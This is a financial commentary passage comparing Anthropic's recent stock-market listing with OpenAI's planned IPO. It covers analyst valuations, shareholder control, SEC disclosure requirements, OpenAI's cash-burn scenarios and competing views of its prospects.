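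Professional opinions on the shares vary widely. Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush began coverage with positive views and price targets of up to $150, which would value Anthropic at $2.7 trillion. None of the three was among the offering's 22 underwriters, so they had no fee from the listing to protect. But as brokers they earn money when clients trade, and they may want Anthropic's business later. Analysts at the underwriting banks usually wait 25 days before publishing, so their views should appear from mid-December. Those views deserve more suspicion because the banks earn fees from the listing.

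At the other extreme, the stock research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. That is only about $12 billion more than Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the valuation would make sense only if the company's fixed computing contracts led to very large losses. When the shares fell below $83, investment manager Peter Andersen took a milder view, telling Reuters that Anthropic had "probably" come to market overpriced, like most new listings.

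Shareholders also get very little control. Fortune reported in October that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board and that a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated public purpose. They could lawfully accept slower growth for safety, and public shareholders could not outvote them. Projections based on the growth rates above should allow for that possibility.

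### What OpenAI's prospectus will have to explain

OpenAI's S-1 will probably contain the leaked figures. A company of its size must include three years of audited income statements, and a registration that takes effect after mid-February 2027 must include audited results for 2026. If OpenAI lists in spring 2027, the filing would cover 2024, 2025 and 2026, and readers could check Zitron's numbers line by line.

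Because OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue has barely changed since 2025, the gaps in the leaked accounts still matter to its future shareholders.

OpenAI will need to explain how much of its $41.55 billion fair-value charge in 2025 came from warrants, because a successful listing could produce another large paper loss on any warrants still counted as liabilities. It should also identify in the notes the outside holders who bore $21.82 billion of the 2025 loss. New shareholders need to know whether those holders have since exchanged their stakes for ordinary shares, because this affects how much of the company each share represents.

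SEC rules should make OpenAI disclose the main terms of its agreements with Microsoft, because a company must describe significant dealings with anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. The most important term is how much of its revenue OpenAI must pay Microsoft, and for how long. If the 20% rate in press reports still applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, it would pay Microsoft about $10 billion a year at the current run rate.

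**The cost of free users.** *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay. That leaves about 1.1 billion free users, so each dollar OpenAI spends per free user per year adds about $1.1 billion to its annual expenses. Investors will want to know how much OpenAI spends on each free user and which expense line includes that spending.

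Brockman called OpenAI "a very simple business" that obtains computing power and resells it at a positive margin. OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was positive, but that figure excludes research and development, and OpenAI must keep spending on new models to have something worth reselling.

Anthropic's filing will make it difficult for OpenAI to disclose less. Investors can now see Anthropic's compute spending, its large-customer share, when its commitments fall due and how it defines its run rate. They will ask OpenAI for the same. Tully notes that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI leaves that measure out, investors will probably assume the figure is bad.

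The SEC normally publishes its staff's letters to a company, and the company's replies, no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. If the staff questioned Anthropic's gross reporting of cloud sales, the replies should show how it defended the practice, and OpenAI will have to justify its net reporting to the same regulator.

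OpenAI is also changing its main measure of success. In early December Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). This is expected future revenue, reduced to reflect how long it will take to arrive. It is a sensible internal target for a company with many users who pay nothing, but it is no substitute for recognised revenue in a prospectus because it depends on forecasts.

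### How much money OpenAI needs

OpenAI's July forecast of $278 billion in cash burn from 2026 to 2030 leaves about $253 billion for the last four years, if it included the $25 billion originally planned for 2026. This year's burn, now expected to be $45 billion, is 80% above that plan. The table below assumes that the $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet is all cash and will still be there at the end of December:

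| Cash burn from 2027 to 2030 | Total, $ billion | Needed beyond $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $45 billion a year | 180 | 50 |
| Matches the July forecast | 253 | 123 |
| Exceeds the July forecast by 80% | 455 | 325 |

The middle case requires OpenAI to raise slightly more than Anthropic raised in its listing, and leaves OpenAI with no cash at the end of 2030. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell about 10% of the company to raise that much, and 26% in the last case. Such a large overrun every year is unlikely, since OpenAI could cut spending or get suppliers to finance more of it, but investors can't dismiss it after 2026.

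OpenAI can therefore stay in business without listing within months, but it needs a much larger source of money than its current private round. Anthropic has shown that public investors can supply that money.

### Two views of OpenAI's prospects

The optimistic case rests on consumers and growth. Aman Verjee, who runs Practical Venture Capital, told Forlini that OpenAI had a strong consumer brand, and Tower added that this could lead to higher margins. Sources also told her that OpenAI's prospectus would show accelerating revenue. Verjee and Tower both manage venture funds, which generally benefit when large technology listings succeed. However, Tower also warned about investment losses, which suggests that he isn't simply promoting the sector.

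The growth argument was sound when Forlini published it in late October, but OpenAI's flat run rate since September has made it much weaker.

The consumer argument is harder to judge because advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old. Brockman puts the run rate for advertising at $2 billion to $3 billion. The upper figure comes from Friar, who multiplied $8.2 million of spending on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, by 365. She warned against overselling it, and Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI has not earned that much from advertising. Even $3 billion would be only 6% of OpenAI's total run rate and about $2.70 a year for each free user. Advertising will improve OpenAI's margins only if it brings in more than those users cost, and neither Brockman nor Friar has said how much that is.

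OpenAI's spokesperson also pointed to business sales, which doubled on a run-rate basis in the third quarter, and to new opportunities in areas like cybersecurity. The company has a reason to choose its best figures because it is preparing to sell shares. Still, the doubling matches its reported revenue for that quarter, and Brockman says ChatGPT subscriptions have picked up in the fourth quarter.

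The pessimistic case starts with the funding round. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" to get existing investors to take part. Anonymous accounts like this need some caution, because investors who are still negotiating may hope that public doubts will lower the price. But OpenAI has already cut both the size of the round and its valuation, which is stronger evidence.

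The Financial Times also suggested that Anthropic's debut below the expected $2 trillion had made investors more careful about OpenAI. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic's closing share price on 7 December valued it at about $2.1 trillion. A high price for Anthropic could help OpenAI by showing that investors will pay for AI companies. It could also hurt OpenAI if investors choose to buy Anthropic instead, since it has more revenue and far smaller losses.

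The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the same newspaper's view that it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry. Anthropic had about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 and overtook it within two quarters, so two flat months don't show which company will be larger when OpenAI lists.
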